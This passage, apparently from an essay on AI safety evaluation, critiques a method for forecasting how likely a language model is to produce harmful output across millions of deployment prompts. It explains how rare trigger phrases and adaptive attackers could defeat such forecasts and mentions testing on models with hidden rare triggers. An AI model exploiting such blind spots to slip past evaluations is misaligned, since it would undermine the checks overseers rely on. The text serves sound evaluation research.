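A small separate group of dangerous prompts, like the narrow bump between samples, could make the method fail entirely. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the bad output. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing all such prompts, and the forecast would then be the same as if they did not exist. A million prompts would contain about ten of them, so the true highest probability is almost certainly 100%, not 6.5%.

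The forecasts also assume that tested and future prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not their distribution. The forecasts can be corrected for some shifts. If no kind of prompt becomes more than ten times as common, the worst of 100,000 new prompts should be no worse than the forecast for a million old ones. In the example, this raises the figure from 1.7% to a limit of 6.5%. But no such correction exists for kinds of prompts that the evaluation could never have included. Jones and colleagues mention attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new applications for it. Updating the model also invalidates the forecast, because it changes the elicitation probabilities.

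The method addresses a fourth-view question, about a population of prompts rather than a single prompt, so it cannot identify which untested prompt is dangerous or determine whether the response to that prompt has changed. Like the second view, it relies on an assumption about shape, in this case the shape of a distribution's tail.

A company could test this assumption by recording its forecast before release, then measuring elicitation probabilities on a random sample of the prompts that arrive and comparing the highest with the forecast for a sample of that size. Jones and colleagues suggest using such measurements to update the forecasts during deployment. Agreement up to 100,000 prompts would support a forecast for a million, although the tail could still change shape beyond the range measured. Showing that the method works in general would require testing it on many models and behaviours,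 including models in which researchers have hidden rare triggers.
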